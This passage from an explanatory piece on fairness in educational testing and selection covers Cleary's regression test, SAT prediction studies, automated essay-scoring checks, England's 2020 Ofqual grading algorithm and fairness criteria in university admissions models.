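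The utility model has its own problem, which is that a small change in the weight can greatly change who is admitted. With a weight just under 2.7, the university admits 600 and 200, but with a weight just over 2.7, it gives all 800 places to B. To get a result in between, the university must specify how quickly the value of each additional graduate from B declines as their number grows. Camilli favors making values explicit but doubts that people could agree on the utilities.

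Work on quantitative definitions of fairness nearly stopped after 1976. In 2001, Cole wrote that the research had produced no clear test of fairness and that the testing profession's views often differed from the public's.

### From Cleary's definition to the testing *Standards*

Cleary's approach outlasted its rivals partly because it suited test developers. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that a developer may not know who will take a test or how many places a college has. Thorndike's and Cole's rules require both facts because they apply to how a college uses a test, whereas Cleary's applies to the test itself. Cleary's approach also matched what Cole described as the most common selection procedure, choosing applicants by predicted success. The other rules usually required different cutoffs for different groups. Critics called these quotas, and they later ran into legal problems.

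The regression approach became part of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the profession's main guidance in the United States. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish the *Standards* jointly. Under the 1999 edition, researchers who compare predictions across groups should calculate a separate regression equation for each group or do something equivalent. The current edition, from 2014, uses the term "predictive bias" for group differences in how scores relate to outcomes.

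The *Standards* have always treated fairness as more than prediction. The twelve fairness standards of 1999, which Camilli reproduces, also cover offensive content, unnecessary reading demands and equal treatment during the test. But the only standard devoted to predicting later outcomes describes Cleary's kind of analysis, and none of the twelve requires that capable applicants from different groups have the same chance of selection.

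Test developers also look for bias in individual questions. They check whether students from one group get a question right more often than equally able students from another, a difference called differential item functioning. Since nobody can observe ability directly, they usually match students on their total test score. This detects a question that is unusually hard for one group. But if every question is harder for that group by the same amount, the group's total scores are lower too, so matching on them hides the bias. Cleary had encountered this limit in earlier work with Thomas Hilton on the Preliminary SAT. They concluded that if the test was discriminatory, the cause was mostly the test as a whole, not particular sets of questions.

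In June 2024, the three organisations announced the committee that is revising the *Standards* (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). Respondents to an NCME survey wanted the new edition to cover AI and machine learning and to address fairness throughout (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*). In September 2026, NCME's *Testing Standards* page still listed the 2014 edition as current.

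### What the prediction studies find

Cole wrote that the early studies very rarely found predictions that were too low for minority students. Larger studies later confirmed that the SAT tends to overpredict Black students' grades. *Differential Validity, Differential Prediction, and College Admission Testing* (Young, 2001), a review of the research, reports that predictions on a four-point grade scale averaged 0.11 too high for Black students, about a third of the distance between a B and a B+, and 0.06 too low for women. By Cleary's definition, the tests are slightly biased in favour of Black students and against women.

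That reading depends on how accurately the test measures ability. Suppose ability determines grades in exactly the same way in two groups, and the test measures ability with the same random error in both. Because of that error, the best estimate of a student's ability lies between her score and her group's average:

estimated ability = r × score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores within a group that reflects real differences in ability. If r is 0.9 and the groups' averages are 100 points apart, two students with the same score, one from each group, differ by 10 points in estimated ability. A single regression line for both groups therefore overpredicts for the group with the lower average, even though the test works the same way for everyone.

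The same effect can hide a real bias. If the test also understated the ability of everyone in the lower-scoring group by about 11 points, the two errors would cancel and Cleary's check would detect no bias. Equal measurement and equal prediction are different requirements, and researchers are still working out how measurement relates to fair selection. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects and extends earlier results.

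Colleges also have grades only for students who enrolled, which is the selective labels problem again. Scores at a selective college fall in a narrow range, where even a good test correlates weakly with grades. Statisticians can correct for this, but the correction may change how groups compare. Cleary describes an analysis of public colleges in Georgia, where scores varied about half as much in the Black colleges as in the white ones. Before the correction, scores correlated with grades more weakly for Black women than for other women, and the correlations for men did not differ significantly. After it, the correlation was stronger for Black students than for others. The correction relies on the assumption that the pattern among enrolled students also holds for people the college never admitted.

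Grades may themselves be unfair. Thorndike complained in 1971 that participants in the debate treated the outcome as "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased". If instructors mark Black students too harshly, or a college gives them less support, their grades fall below the prediction and the regression makes the test look biased in their favour. Course choice can also affect the comparison. If women more often choose departments that grade leniently, their averages will exceed the prediction without any fault in the test. Cleary matched some of the students in her study on curriculum to rule out this kind of explanation.

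Other outcomes can give a different impression. Camilli cites research by Linda Wightman on minority law students whom schools would have rejected on grades and test scores alone. Between 72% and 88% of them passed the bar exam. Camilli also cites a study of employment tests in which Black and white candidates differed by about one standard deviation on the test but only a third of one in job performance. Both findings show that a strict cutoff can exclude many capable people, though neither proves that the tests mispredict.

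### The same check for machine-scored essays

When software scores essays, the human rater's score takes the place of college grades as the outcome. ETS researchers set out a widely used check in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). For each group, the evaluator calculates

(average machine score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

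and flags the group if the result is above 0.10 or below −0.10. If the standard deviation is 1.2 points, a group can lose an average of 0.12 points before anyone has to investigate.

In *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays*, ETS researchers Johnson and Zhang (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 13,121 student essays on a six-point scale without showing it any scored examples. It scored essays by white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points below the human raters, and essays by Asian American students about 1.1 points below. The standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 6 can't exceed 2.5, so the gap for each of these groups is more than three times the ETS limit of 0.1 standard deviations. Adding 0.9 points to every score would remove most of the gap. But Asian American students would still score about 0.2 points below the human ratings, which breaks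 the limit unless the standard deviation is above 2, and that is implausibly wide for this scale. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones may do better or worse.

The ETS check is weaker than Cleary's because it compares only averages. A machine could give a group's strong essays half a point too little and its weak essays half a point too much, and still pass the check for that group. Cleary's method would detect the difference in the slope of the regression line.

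Even a machine that passes both checks can be unfair to good writers in a low-scoring group. Suppose human raters give one group an average score of 4 and the other an average of 3, and the machine's scores are calibrated to the human scores in each group but capture only 70% of their variation. The machine's average then matches the human average in each group. But among essays that human raters scored 4, the machine's average is 4 in the first group and about 3.7 in the second, because an imperfect prediction falls partway back toward the group's average. Cole saw the same conflict in admissions.

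## What did England's 2020 grading algorithm do, and to whom was it unfair?

In England in 2020, predictions replaced exams, and these predictions pulled each student's grade toward the average at that student's school or college.

In March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. The cancelled exams included GCSEs, which students take at 16, and A levels, which most take in three subjects at 18 and which universities use to choose applicants. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to find another way to award grades. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed it to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual published its method on A-level results day in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

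### What the teachers supplied

For each student and subject, schools and colleges (which exam boards call "centres") submitted a **centre assessment grade**, the grade they judged the student would most likely have achieved if the exams had gone ahead. They also ranked the students within each grade.

Research on earlier teacher estimates suggested that the rankings would be more reliable than the grades. About half of the estimates matched the student's eventual grade, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. But the estimates correlated fairly strongly with the results, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.85. Ofqual concluded that teachers could rank their students correctly even when they graded them all too generously.

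The grades that teachers submitted in 2020 would have raised the share of A-level entries with an A or A* from 25.2% to 37.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had graded students on what they could do on a good day. The grades would have been somewhat distorted even without this generosity. Suppose ten students each have a 60% chance of a B and a 40% chance of a C. B is the most likely grade for each, so a teacher who follows the instructions submits ten Bs, although only about six students would have earned one.

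### The model, step by step

Ofqual tested eleven statistical methods and chose the **Direct Centre Performance model**. It had predicted past results well and was easier than the alternatives to explain and to run consistently across four exam boards. The model fixed how many of each grade a school could have in a subject, and the teachers' ranking then determined which students got them.

Ofqual's worked example is a school with 35 students taking an A level in 2020. The exam boards started with the school's record in that subject over the previous three years. Of its 89 past students, 17 (19.1%) had got an A or above.

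Next, the boards checked whether the 2020 students were stronger or weaker than their predecessors. They sorted students across the country into tenths by average GCSE result and recorded the grades each tenth went on to get in the subject, in a table called a prediction matrix. In Ofqual's example, 78.6% of students in the top tenth got an A or above, compared with 44.8% in the second tenth and 1.1% in the bottom one. The matrix predicts that 18.8% of the school's past students and 22.5% of its 2020 students would get an A or above, so the new group looks stronger by 3.7 percentage points.

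Some students had no GCSE results on record, so the boards scaled the adjustment down. They multiplied it by the share of students with a record, using the past or the current share, whichever was lower. In the example that was the current share, 31 of 35, or 0.89. If c is the school's past result, p and q are the predictions for past and current students, and r is the match rate, then the share of students who can get an A or above is

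c + r × (q − p) = 19.1 + 0.89 × (22.5 − 18.8) = 22.4%

The boards repeated this for every grade and rounded the results to whole students. (Ofqual's own calculation contains misprints that lead to 22.7% instead of 22.4%, but eight students get an A or above either way.)

| Grade or better | Past students | Predicted, past | Predicted, 2020 | School's result for 2020 | Students out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
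| A* | 6.7% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 3 |
| A | 19.1% | 18.8% | 22.5% | 22.4% | 8 |
| B | 42.7% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 47.5% | 17 |
| C | 74.2% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 79.1% | 28 |
| D | 88.8% | 84.1% | 88.0% | 92.3% | 32 |
| E | 95.5% | 95.9% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 34 |

The boards then used the teachers' ranking to assign grades according to these numbers. The top three students got an A*, the next five an A, and so on. The student ranked 35th failed, whatever grade her teachers had given her, largely because four of the school's 89 past students had failed.

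In the last step, the boards adjusted grades to bring national results close to the prediction for each subject. They first converted each student's rank into an artificial mark, with 100 marks to a grade. In the example, the student ranked eighth gets about 507, just above the provisional boundary of 500 for an A, and the student ranked ninth gets about 492. The boards then moved the boundaries for the whole country at once. If the boundary for an A had risen to 510, the eighth student would have dropped to a B. Senior examiners normally look at students' work before they settle a boundary, but in 2020 they had no exam scripts.

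The model made no allowance for improving schools. Ofqual considered this and found that steady trends were rare. In 2015 and 2016, only 0.8% of schools and colleges had GCSE results that beat the average national change in both years. Extrapolating trends would probably have added more error than it removed, but leaving them out disadvantaged students at the few schools that were improving.

### A strong student at a weak school

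The formula does respond to an unusually strong student, but only slightly. Suppose none of the 90 students who took a subject at a school in the past three years got an A, and 30 students are taking it in 2020. Twenty-nine of them, like the earlier students, have GCSE results that put them in the sixth tenth nationally, where 3.8% get an A or above. The other student is in the second tenth, where 44.8% do.

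Her GCSEs raise the prediction for the class from 3.8% to 5.2%. The school's past result was zero, so its new allowance is about 1.4% of 30 students, or 0.41 of an A, which rounds to none. She ranks first and still gets a B at best, unless the national boundary for an A comes down. Her teachers may have submitted an A or an A* for her, but in a class this size their grades affected only the order of the students.

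If she were in the top tenth instead, the allowance would be 0.75 of a place, which rounds up to one, so she would get an A. She still could not get an A*, even though 36% of students with such GCSE results do. If she had done badly at GCSE and improved a lot since, the allowance would not rise.

### Small classes kept their teachers' grades

Past results are a poor guide to a class of three, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades where numbers were small. It measured size with the harmonic mean of the number of students in 2020 and the total in the past data:

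H = 1 / (0.5/current students + 0.5/past students)

Where H was below 5, students received their centre assessment grades. Where it was above 15, they received the model's grades. In between, the boards blended the two, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − H)/10. For a school that entered the same number of students for an A level every year, H is 1.5 times the class size. A class of three therefore kept its teachers' grades, a class of six got a blend with 60% of the weight on them, and a class of ten got the model's grades.

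Because teachers' centre assessment grades were generous, this rule favoured subjects that few people take. At about 70% of the schools and colleges that offered German, students received these grades unchanged, and the share of German entries with an A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points from 2019. In psychology, students received them unchanged at only 8% of schools and colleges, and the share rose by half a percentage point. The effect is visible even among students who took both mathematics and the harder, less popular further mathematics. The share of these students who got a higher grade in further mathematics than in mathematics rose from 0.2% in 2019 to 3.1% in 2020.

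It also seems to have favoured some types of school. The table shows the share of A-level entries with an A or above.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Change from 2019 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) schools | 45.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive schools | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies | 24.9% | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 37.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
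| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 21.6% | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

The small-entry rule probably explains much of the gap between the top and bottom rows, because independent schools tend to have small classes and colleges large ones. Part of the rise at independent schools may be a recovery from poor results in 2019. But colleges' results also fell that year, and their share in 2020 was still below its 2018 level.

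Ofqual had expected the rule to push grades up. It could have kept the national totals steady by grading larger classes more harshly, but it decided against this because students in those classes would have been marked down to offset generous grades given to others. That was the better choice, but a student from a large college could still lose a university place because her competitors' grades rose and hers did not.

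### What the accuracy tests assumed

The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades, about 281,000 in all, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Noden, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, found that 10.3% of A-level candidates received a total of three or more grades less across all their subjects than their teachers had submitted. These students most commonly lost one grade in each of three subjects.

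The teachers' grades were too high overall, so a lowered grade was not necessarily wrong. To estimate how often the model would be wrong, Ofqual used it to predict the 2019 results from earlier years' data. Among schools with at least ten students in a subject, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects.

Being within one grade is a lenient standard. If Ofqual had given every A-level entry in 2019 a B, it would have been within one grade 68% of the time. A student can also lose her university place because of a one-grade error.

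A more serious weakness was that the test didn't use teachers' rankings. Nobody had collected them in 2019, so Ofqual ranked students by their marks in that year's exams. In effect, this gave the model a perfect ranking, taken from the exams it was supposed to replace. In 2020 the rankings came from teachers, and in some schools managers merged the lists from several classes without consulting the classes' teachers. The test therefore measures how well the model predicted the number of each grade at a school, but not how often the whole procedure gave students the right grade. Ofqual did note that its accuracy figures assumed correct rankings.

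### The criteria Ofqual used

Ofqual wanted students to get the grades they would most likely have achieved. Using the 2019 predictions for eight subjects, it checked whether the model's results were too high or too low at schools with more girls, more poor students or more students from ethnic minorities. It concluded that the model did not favour or penalise any of these groups. Like the ETS check on essay scores, this one compared only averages.

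Ofqual's other criterion was that standardisation "should not widen (or for that matter narrow) existing attainment gaps" between groups. Unlike demographic parity, this criterion allows a difference between students from rich and poor families, as long as the difference is about the same as when everyone sat exams. It is not one of the six standard definitions.

A reasonable argument for this is that a grade is supposed to certify what a student can do. A grading formula that hides the effects of worse schooling gives universities false information and does nothing to improve the schooling. Ofqual also refused to adjust grades by group to correct for any bias in teachers' judgements. Such adjustments would have moved some students above others in the ranking because of their ethnicity or background, and 64% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation agreed that it should not make them.

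The calculated grades did fairly well by this criterion. The table shows percentage-point gaps in the share of A-level entries graded A or above.

| Gap | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students not eligible for free school meals, minus those eligible | 6.8 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Least deprived third of students, minus most deprived third | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| White students minus Black students | 8.4 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
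| Girls minus boys | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The gap for pupils on free school meals, which go to children from low-income families, was slightly wider than in either of the previous two years. The gap by neighbourhood deprivation narrowed. Ofqual judged these changes to be ordinary fluctuation and found no evidence of bias. It reached much the same conclusion in a fuller analysis published in December 2020. According to Noden and colleagues, the one significant change that analysis found at A level was that boys' earlier advantage over girls had closed.

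This is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because the model was almost certain to pass. The model gave each school roughly its previous results, so any gap that arises because poor and rich students attend different schools would carry over to 2020. Ofqual made this point itself when explaining why the model should not make gaps worse. The analysis of students' actual grades also tested whether teachers had ranked disadvantaged students lower than exams would have, and found no sign that they had.

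The data on students' backgrounds was also incomplete. It came from a government database, and Noden and colleagues, who used the same data as the December analysis, could not match 16.8% of candidates to it. Background information was missing for more than 40% of candidates at independent schools and sixth-form colleges, the types of institution whose results had diverged most.

Noden and colleagues instead examined which students had lost the most compared with their teachers' grades. After accounting for students' schools or colleges and subjects, they found no link between the chance of losing three or more grades and family background, special educational needs or the language spoken at home. That chance was about one percentage point higher for girls than for boys, and for Asian students than for white students.

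This finding is less reassuring than it sounds because the analysis took account of the school. Within a school and subject, the model kept students in their teachers' order, so it could do little to treat rich and poor classmates differently. The large differences were between schools. If poor students were concentrated in schools that lost more, a comparison within schools would not show it. Noden and colleagues did not set out to explain why some schools lost more than others.

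### The complaint about individual fairness

Results came out on 13 August, and students were soon protesting in London. They objected that their grades depended on how other students at their school had done in earlier years. Few complained about the gap between groups.

This is a complaint about individual fairness, in the terms of Dwork and colleagues. For example, two schools might each have 35 students who are equally able this year and whose GCSE results match those of their predecessors. In the past, 19% of students at the first school got an A or above, compared with 40% at the second. The model would give seven students at the first school an A or above, and fourteen at the second. The students ranked eighth to fourteenth would get a B at the first school and an A at the second, although they know just as much. The model grades them differently because their schools have different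 records, and the protesters did not accept a school's record as a relevant difference between students for grading.

Ofqual could reply that schools affect exam results too. If similar students have got fewer As at the first school for years, perhaps it teaches the subject badly, and its 2020 students would also have fallen short in an exam. That is a fair point about the average student there, but an exam would have let a student who had overcome bad teaching prove it, and the model did not. This is Hu's reference class problem again, since she could be grouped with students at her school or with students who had similar GCSE results.

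Ofqual also defended the model as "unbiased", meaning that its predictions were not too high or too low on average. But it could still be unfair to students who would have earned top grades. At the imaginary school with no past As, the model misses every outstanding student, while at a school with a long record of As it finds most of them. This gap in false negative rates violates equal opportunity. There was a hint of the problem in Ofqual's own tests, where predictions for A-level biology became less accurate as schools' previous results got worse. Ofqual said this was not a sign of disadvantage because the estimates were unbiased, but it had not tested whether students who really got an A were equally likely to be predicted one at every kind of school.

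Ofqual recognised that giving students too low a grade would do far more harm than giving them too high a grade, because the grades were meant to let them move on to the next stage of education. It therefore chose the generous option in several smaller decisions. But it would not let grades be generous overall, because that would have broken the minister's instruction and, in its view, been unfair to students in other years.

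Before the results, 54% of responses to Ofqual's consultation supported its priority of giving statistical predictions more weight than teachers' grades. This was easier to agree to because people did not yet know which students it would hurt.

### The reversal and its effects

On 17 August, four days after the results, Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. Each student instead received the higher of their calculated grade and their centre assessment grade. Noden and colleagues found that 68% of A-level candidates had at least one grade raised as a result. The government also lifted its cap on university places because many more students now met the conditions of their offers.

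The teachers' grades were, on average, about half a grade higher than results in previous years. Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, looked for signs that teachers had also favoured particular groups. They compared the 2020 grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019, holding students' earlier attainment and other characteristics constant. Most patterns had barely changed. At A level, girls gained slightly relative to boys, as did students in the most deprived areas relative to others. Independent schools gained a little more than other schools, and sixth-form colleges a little less. Apart from earlier attainment, the student and school characteristics they studied together explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades.

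Teacher grades did not open up the large gaps between groups that some people had feared. They did about as well as the algorithm by Ofqual's criterion of unchanged gaps, so the criterion could hardly distinguish between two methods that disagreed about 41% of A-level grades.

The reversal was also unfair to some people, though this is harder to see. Some schools had used their past results to keep their grades realistic, while others had submitted what their teachers hoped for. Students at the cautious schools now had lower grades than equally good students elsewhere, which is also a failure of individual fairness. Removing such differences had been one of Ofqual's main reasons for standardising grades. Students who sat exams in 2019 also had to compete for jobs and places with people who got their grades more easily.

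Noden and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to know whether the teacher's grade or the calculated grade was closer to what any individual student would have achieved in the exam. This is an extreme case of selective labels, because the outcome is missing for everyone.

### Could any method have satisfied both sides?

Ofqual wanted a grade to represent the same standard at every school and in every year, and it didn't want the gaps between groups to change because there were no exams. The first aim is close to calibration, with schools as the groups. The students wanted individual fairness and protection against grades that were too low.

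With the evidence available, no method could have fully satisfied both. Imagine 100 students like the one in the second GCSE tenth, each at a different school that never gets As. Their teachers have all submitted an A, and 45 of the students would really have got one, as the national figures suggest. The model gives none of them an A and is wrong about 45, while the teachers' grades are wrong about the other 55. A formula that awarded exactly 45 As would get the total right, but it would have to choose the students almost at random. Nobody would have accepted a lottery for grades, even though it would pass Dwork and colleagues' formal test of individual fairness.

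England lacked comparable evidence about each student's own work, and recent reforms had reduced what was available. A-level students no longer took formal assessments before the final summer. Some had done coursework, but the exam boards had not checked the marking. Ofqual arranged autumn exams that let students show what they could do, but these came too late for university courses starting in September.

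Ofqual could probably have found a better compromise by keeping the model for most students and asking examiners to review the work of those whose teachers' grades, and perhaps GCSE results, were far above what their school's record allowed. About 25,000 A-level entries fell by two grades or more, which is a rough guide to how many cases examiners would have reviewed. There was little time for such a review that summer, and it would not have helped students who unfairly lost a single grade. But it would have helped strong students at weak schools without raising everyone else's results.

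The International Baccalaureate, which runs a diploma that students in many countries take instead of A levels, had more evidence about individual students than England did. After cancelling its 2020 exams, it had examiners mark students' coursework, then combined those marks with teachers' predictions and data on each school's past results. Students protested against these grades too. In August, Norway's data protection authority announced that it intended to order the organisation to correct the grades, partly because a school's past results do not measure an individual student's achievement. The organisation raised some grades later that month and lowered none. Coursework had given it a better basis for distinguishing between students' achievement, but people would not accept that a school's record could still change a student's grade.

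## How does the choice of criterion change who is admitted to university?

Ofqual's model had a single, well-defined outcome to predict, the exam grade. A university has to choose what its admissions model predicts, and that choice can change who gets in before anyone applies a fairness criterion.

### Grades, graduation or past decisions

Grades are the outcome available soonest. In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) predicted students' average grade in two compulsory first-semester courses, economics and statistics, in a US master's programme in public policy. This target makes sense because the programme worries about whether students can cope with these courses. But the programme also values public service, and a ranking based only on these grades would put a good statistician above someone with ten years of service.

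Graduation is closer to what most people mean by success, but it takes years to observe and doesn't measure how an applicant would have done elsewhere. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of getting a degree if the university admits her and 75% if it doesn't, because another good university will take her. A second applicant has a 50% chance if admitted and 20% if rejected. A model that predicts graduation ranks the first applicant higher, but a model that predicts how much admission raises the chance of a degree ranks the second higher, because the increase is 30 percentage points for the second applicant and 5 for the first.

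A university can also train a model to predict its admissions officers' past decisions. Every past applicant has a decision on record, so the data are plentiful, but a prediction then counts as correct whenever it matches the officers' judgement. Decisions also depend on who else applied that year. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026) uses data from New York City's high schools to show that models predict decisions less well as the applicant pool becomes less like the one they were trained on.

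Whether an admissions round meets a fairness criterion can depend on how success is measured. Equal opportunity, for instance, protects applicants who would succeed, so the same round could satisfy it if success means first-year grades but not if it means graduation.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A university has no outcome data for the applicants it rejected. This problem, called selective labels, makes it harder to train and evaluate a model.

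Suppose 200 applicants from group B have similar files, and 60 of them (30%) would graduate. Admissions officers interview all 200 and admit the 40 who impress them most, of whom 24 graduate. A model trained on these students' records, which don't include the interviews, will predict a 60% graduation rate for applicants with such files, twice the true rate. If the university then drops the interviews and relies on the model, it will admit many students who drop out. If the officers had judged this group badly, the model could have underestimated the graduation rate instead.

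A university can check predictive parity with its own records, because it only needs to know how the students it admitted did. To check equal opportunity or equal error rates, it also needs to know how the applicants it rejected would have done. Predictive parity is therefore the easiest of the three to check, but the university learns the least from it about the capable applicants it turned away.

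Researchers usually estimate the missing outcomes. Gaebler and colleagues had 13,092 applications but grades for only the 2,159 people who enrolled, so they estimated more than four-fifths of the grades from the application files. They could predict the programme's admissions decisions quite accurately, which suggests that the officers knew little that was missing from the data. Still, any information missing from the data may have mattered most in close cases. The results were similar when they analysed only enrolled students, and when they analysed only applicants with at least a 10% chance of being admitted and enrolling. A university could get better evidence by admitting some borderline applicants by lottery and following their progress, if it were willing to use places for the experiment.

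### Should the model know an applicant's race?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a university should make the most accurate prediction it can, using race if that helps, and address equity through the threshold it sets for each group. They consider it a mistake to hide race from the model, which is many people's first idea for making it fair. In an example from college admissions, they show that including race in the predictor can increase both equity and efficiency.

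A race-blind model can admit fewer students who would graduate than a race-aware model when the same information predicts success differently across racial groups. Suppose test scores predict graduation better than school grades in group A, while grades predict it better in group B. A race-blind model that learns mostly from A will rank applicants by test score. In group B, 50 applicants have high grades and low test scores, and 70% of them would graduate. Another 50 have low grades and high test scores, and 50% of them would graduate. If the university wants 50 people from B, the race-blind model picks the second set and gets 25 graduates, while a race-aware model picks the first and gets 35.

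*Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when race is removed from a different kind of model, one that predicts past decisions. The study used 59,833 applications to a highly selective, engineering-focused US university. The model learned from three years of decisions and ranked the 15,540 applicants in the fourth year. The top fifth formed a pool for admissions officers to review first. Lee and colleagues then deleted the 12 features that described race and ethnicity and retrained the model. In another version, they deleted everything an applicant cannot control, including sex, family background and type of school.

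| Data in the model | Underrepresented minorities in top pool | Low-income applicants | First in family at college | Actually admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 53% | 31% | 27% | 47% |
| No race or ethnicity | 20% | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| Nothing the applicant can't control | 15% | 16% | 11% | 46% |

When race was excluded, the average test score in the top pool rose from the 97.0th percentile to the 97.8th, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT.

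The fall from 53% to 20% largely reflects what the model was trained to predict. Underrepresented minorities made up 16% of applicants that year but 51% of those admitted, so the full model had learned the university's affirmative action policy. Deleting race removed most of that policy from the ranking. The evidence that academic merit barely changed is also limited. Percentiles can show only small differences near the top, about a third of applicants in the later years submitted no score, and being admitted or waitlisted is a result of the old policy. Nobody knows how many people in each pool would have graduated.

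The experiment also shows how much an applicant's ranking depends on luck. Lee and colleagues trained the full model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same data. Only 9% of applicants landed in the top fifth almost every time, while 31% were sometimes in and sometimes out. Without race in the model, these figures were 5% and 42%. Comparing group averages would not detect this problem for individual fairness.

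In *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, a report from the testing company ACT, Edgar Sanchez (2025) concludes that leaving race out of a predictive model introduces no notable bias and may even make the model fairer. ACT has an interest in this result, since Sanchez also favours simple models that use its test. But the finding need not contradict Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues. If grades and test scores predict success in much the same way for every group, race adds little to the prediction. The share of each group admitted can still change a great deal, even if the predictions barely do.

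US universities had to make this change after the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. FutureEd's *Affirmative Action Ban Reduces Minority Student Enrollment at Top Universities* describes a College Board study of more than 12 million students who finished school between 2021 and 2024. The study found that the ruling made high-achieving minority students less likely to enrol at highly selective colleges, as Lee and colleagues' experiment would suggest.

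### Dropping test scores

Critics of admissions tests point out that many poor students never take them. Supporters reply that tests help universities recognise talented students from schools they know little about. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) put both arguments into one mathematical model in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*.

In the model, two groups have the same distribution of skill. The university sees several noisy signals of each applicant's skill, such as grades, recommendations and a test score. It knows how each signal behaves in each group, so it can correct fully for a signal that understates one group's skill on average, but not for noise. If the signals are noisier for group B, the skill estimates for its applicants cluster near the average and fewer reach a high threshold, as in Cole's argument.

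Formally, if σ² is the variance of skill and P is the total precision of a group's signals (the sum of 1/variance of the noise in each), the estimates have variance

σ² × P / (1/σ² + P)

In this example, the two groups are the same size, there are places for 10% of all applicants, and skill is measured in standard deviations from the average. The other parts of the application have a precision of 3 for group A and 1 for group B, and the test adds 1 to the precision for each group. The last two columns show the chance of admission for an outstanding student, whose skill is two standard deviations above the average.

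| Policy | B's share of places | Average skill of those admitted | Outstanding student in A | Outstanding student in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test required, everyone can take it | 45% | 1.50 | 90% | 69% |
| Test required, a third of B can't take it | 36% | 1.44 | 93% | 50% |
| No test | 39% | 1.39 | 87% | 50% |

If everyone can take the test, dropping it hurts group B. If a third of B can't take it, dropping it raises B's share of places from 36% to 39% but lowers the average skill of the class. Outstanding students in B have the same chance of admission on average either way, but those who could take the test lose from the change and those who couldn't gain. With these numbers, dropping the test raises B's share only if fewer than about three-quarters of B can take it. Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists, and that for some values dropping the test improves both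 diversity and academic merit. In simulations with data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved every measure in some realistic cases and worsened every measure in others.

In Gaebler and colleagues' data, adding scores from the GRE, a test for graduate applicants, nearly doubled the share of variation in grades that their model explained, from 18% to 35%. But when they simulated admitting the top 20% of applicants under each model, adding the scores raised the admitted class's average grade only from 3.58 to 3.63 and left 87% of decisions unchanged.

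A formula explains much of this. If predictions and grades follow a normal distribution, the gain in the class's average grade is

σ × (r₁ − r₀) × k

Here σ is the standard deviation of grades, r₁ and r₀ are the correlations between predicted and actual grades with and without the test, and k depends on how selective the university is. Increasing the share of variation explained from 18% to 35% raises the correlation only from 0.43 to 0.59. The two models also disagree mostly about applicants near the threshold, who are similar anyway. The factor k is 1.4 when a university admits 20% of applicants and 2.1 when it admits 5%, so tests matter more at the most selective universities.

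When Gaebler and colleagues also used language models to extract 396 measures from transcripts, essays, résumés and recommendations, the gain from test scores fell to 0.03 grade points. The racial make-up of the class was almost the same with and without the test. The study covers only one graduate programme, and it may be harder to distinguish between 18-year-olds who all have near-perfect school grades. The simulation also keeps the applicant pool fixed, so it leaves out people who, in Garg and colleagues' model, apply only when the test is dropped.

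### Causal rules that end in a lottery

Another group of fairness definitions is causal, based on what would happen under different circumstances. **Counterfactual fairness** requires that an applicant would have had the same chance of admission if her race had been different, along with everything her race may have affected, such as the quality of her school and therefore her test score. **Path-specific fairness** rules out only some of these effects. A university might allow race to affect admission through a student's academic preparation, but not through her access to test coaching. Other causal definitions adapt equal error rates and predictive parity by replacing "graduated" with "would graduate if admitted".

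Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, tested these causal definitions of fairness on a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants in which one group had fewer educational opportunities and so, on average, lower preparation and test scores. For each definition, they found the policy satisfying it that did best on a combined measure of graduates and diversity. In every case, some other policy produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group. They also proved that under most of the definitions this happens for almost every possible distribution of applicants, and that under the causal version of predictive parity it happens in common cases.

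This can happen even without a causal definition. In the earlier admissions example, equal opportunity gave group B 18 more places than equal error rates did, and it also produced 14 more graduates. A university that wants graduates, diversity or both should therefore prefer equal opportunity.

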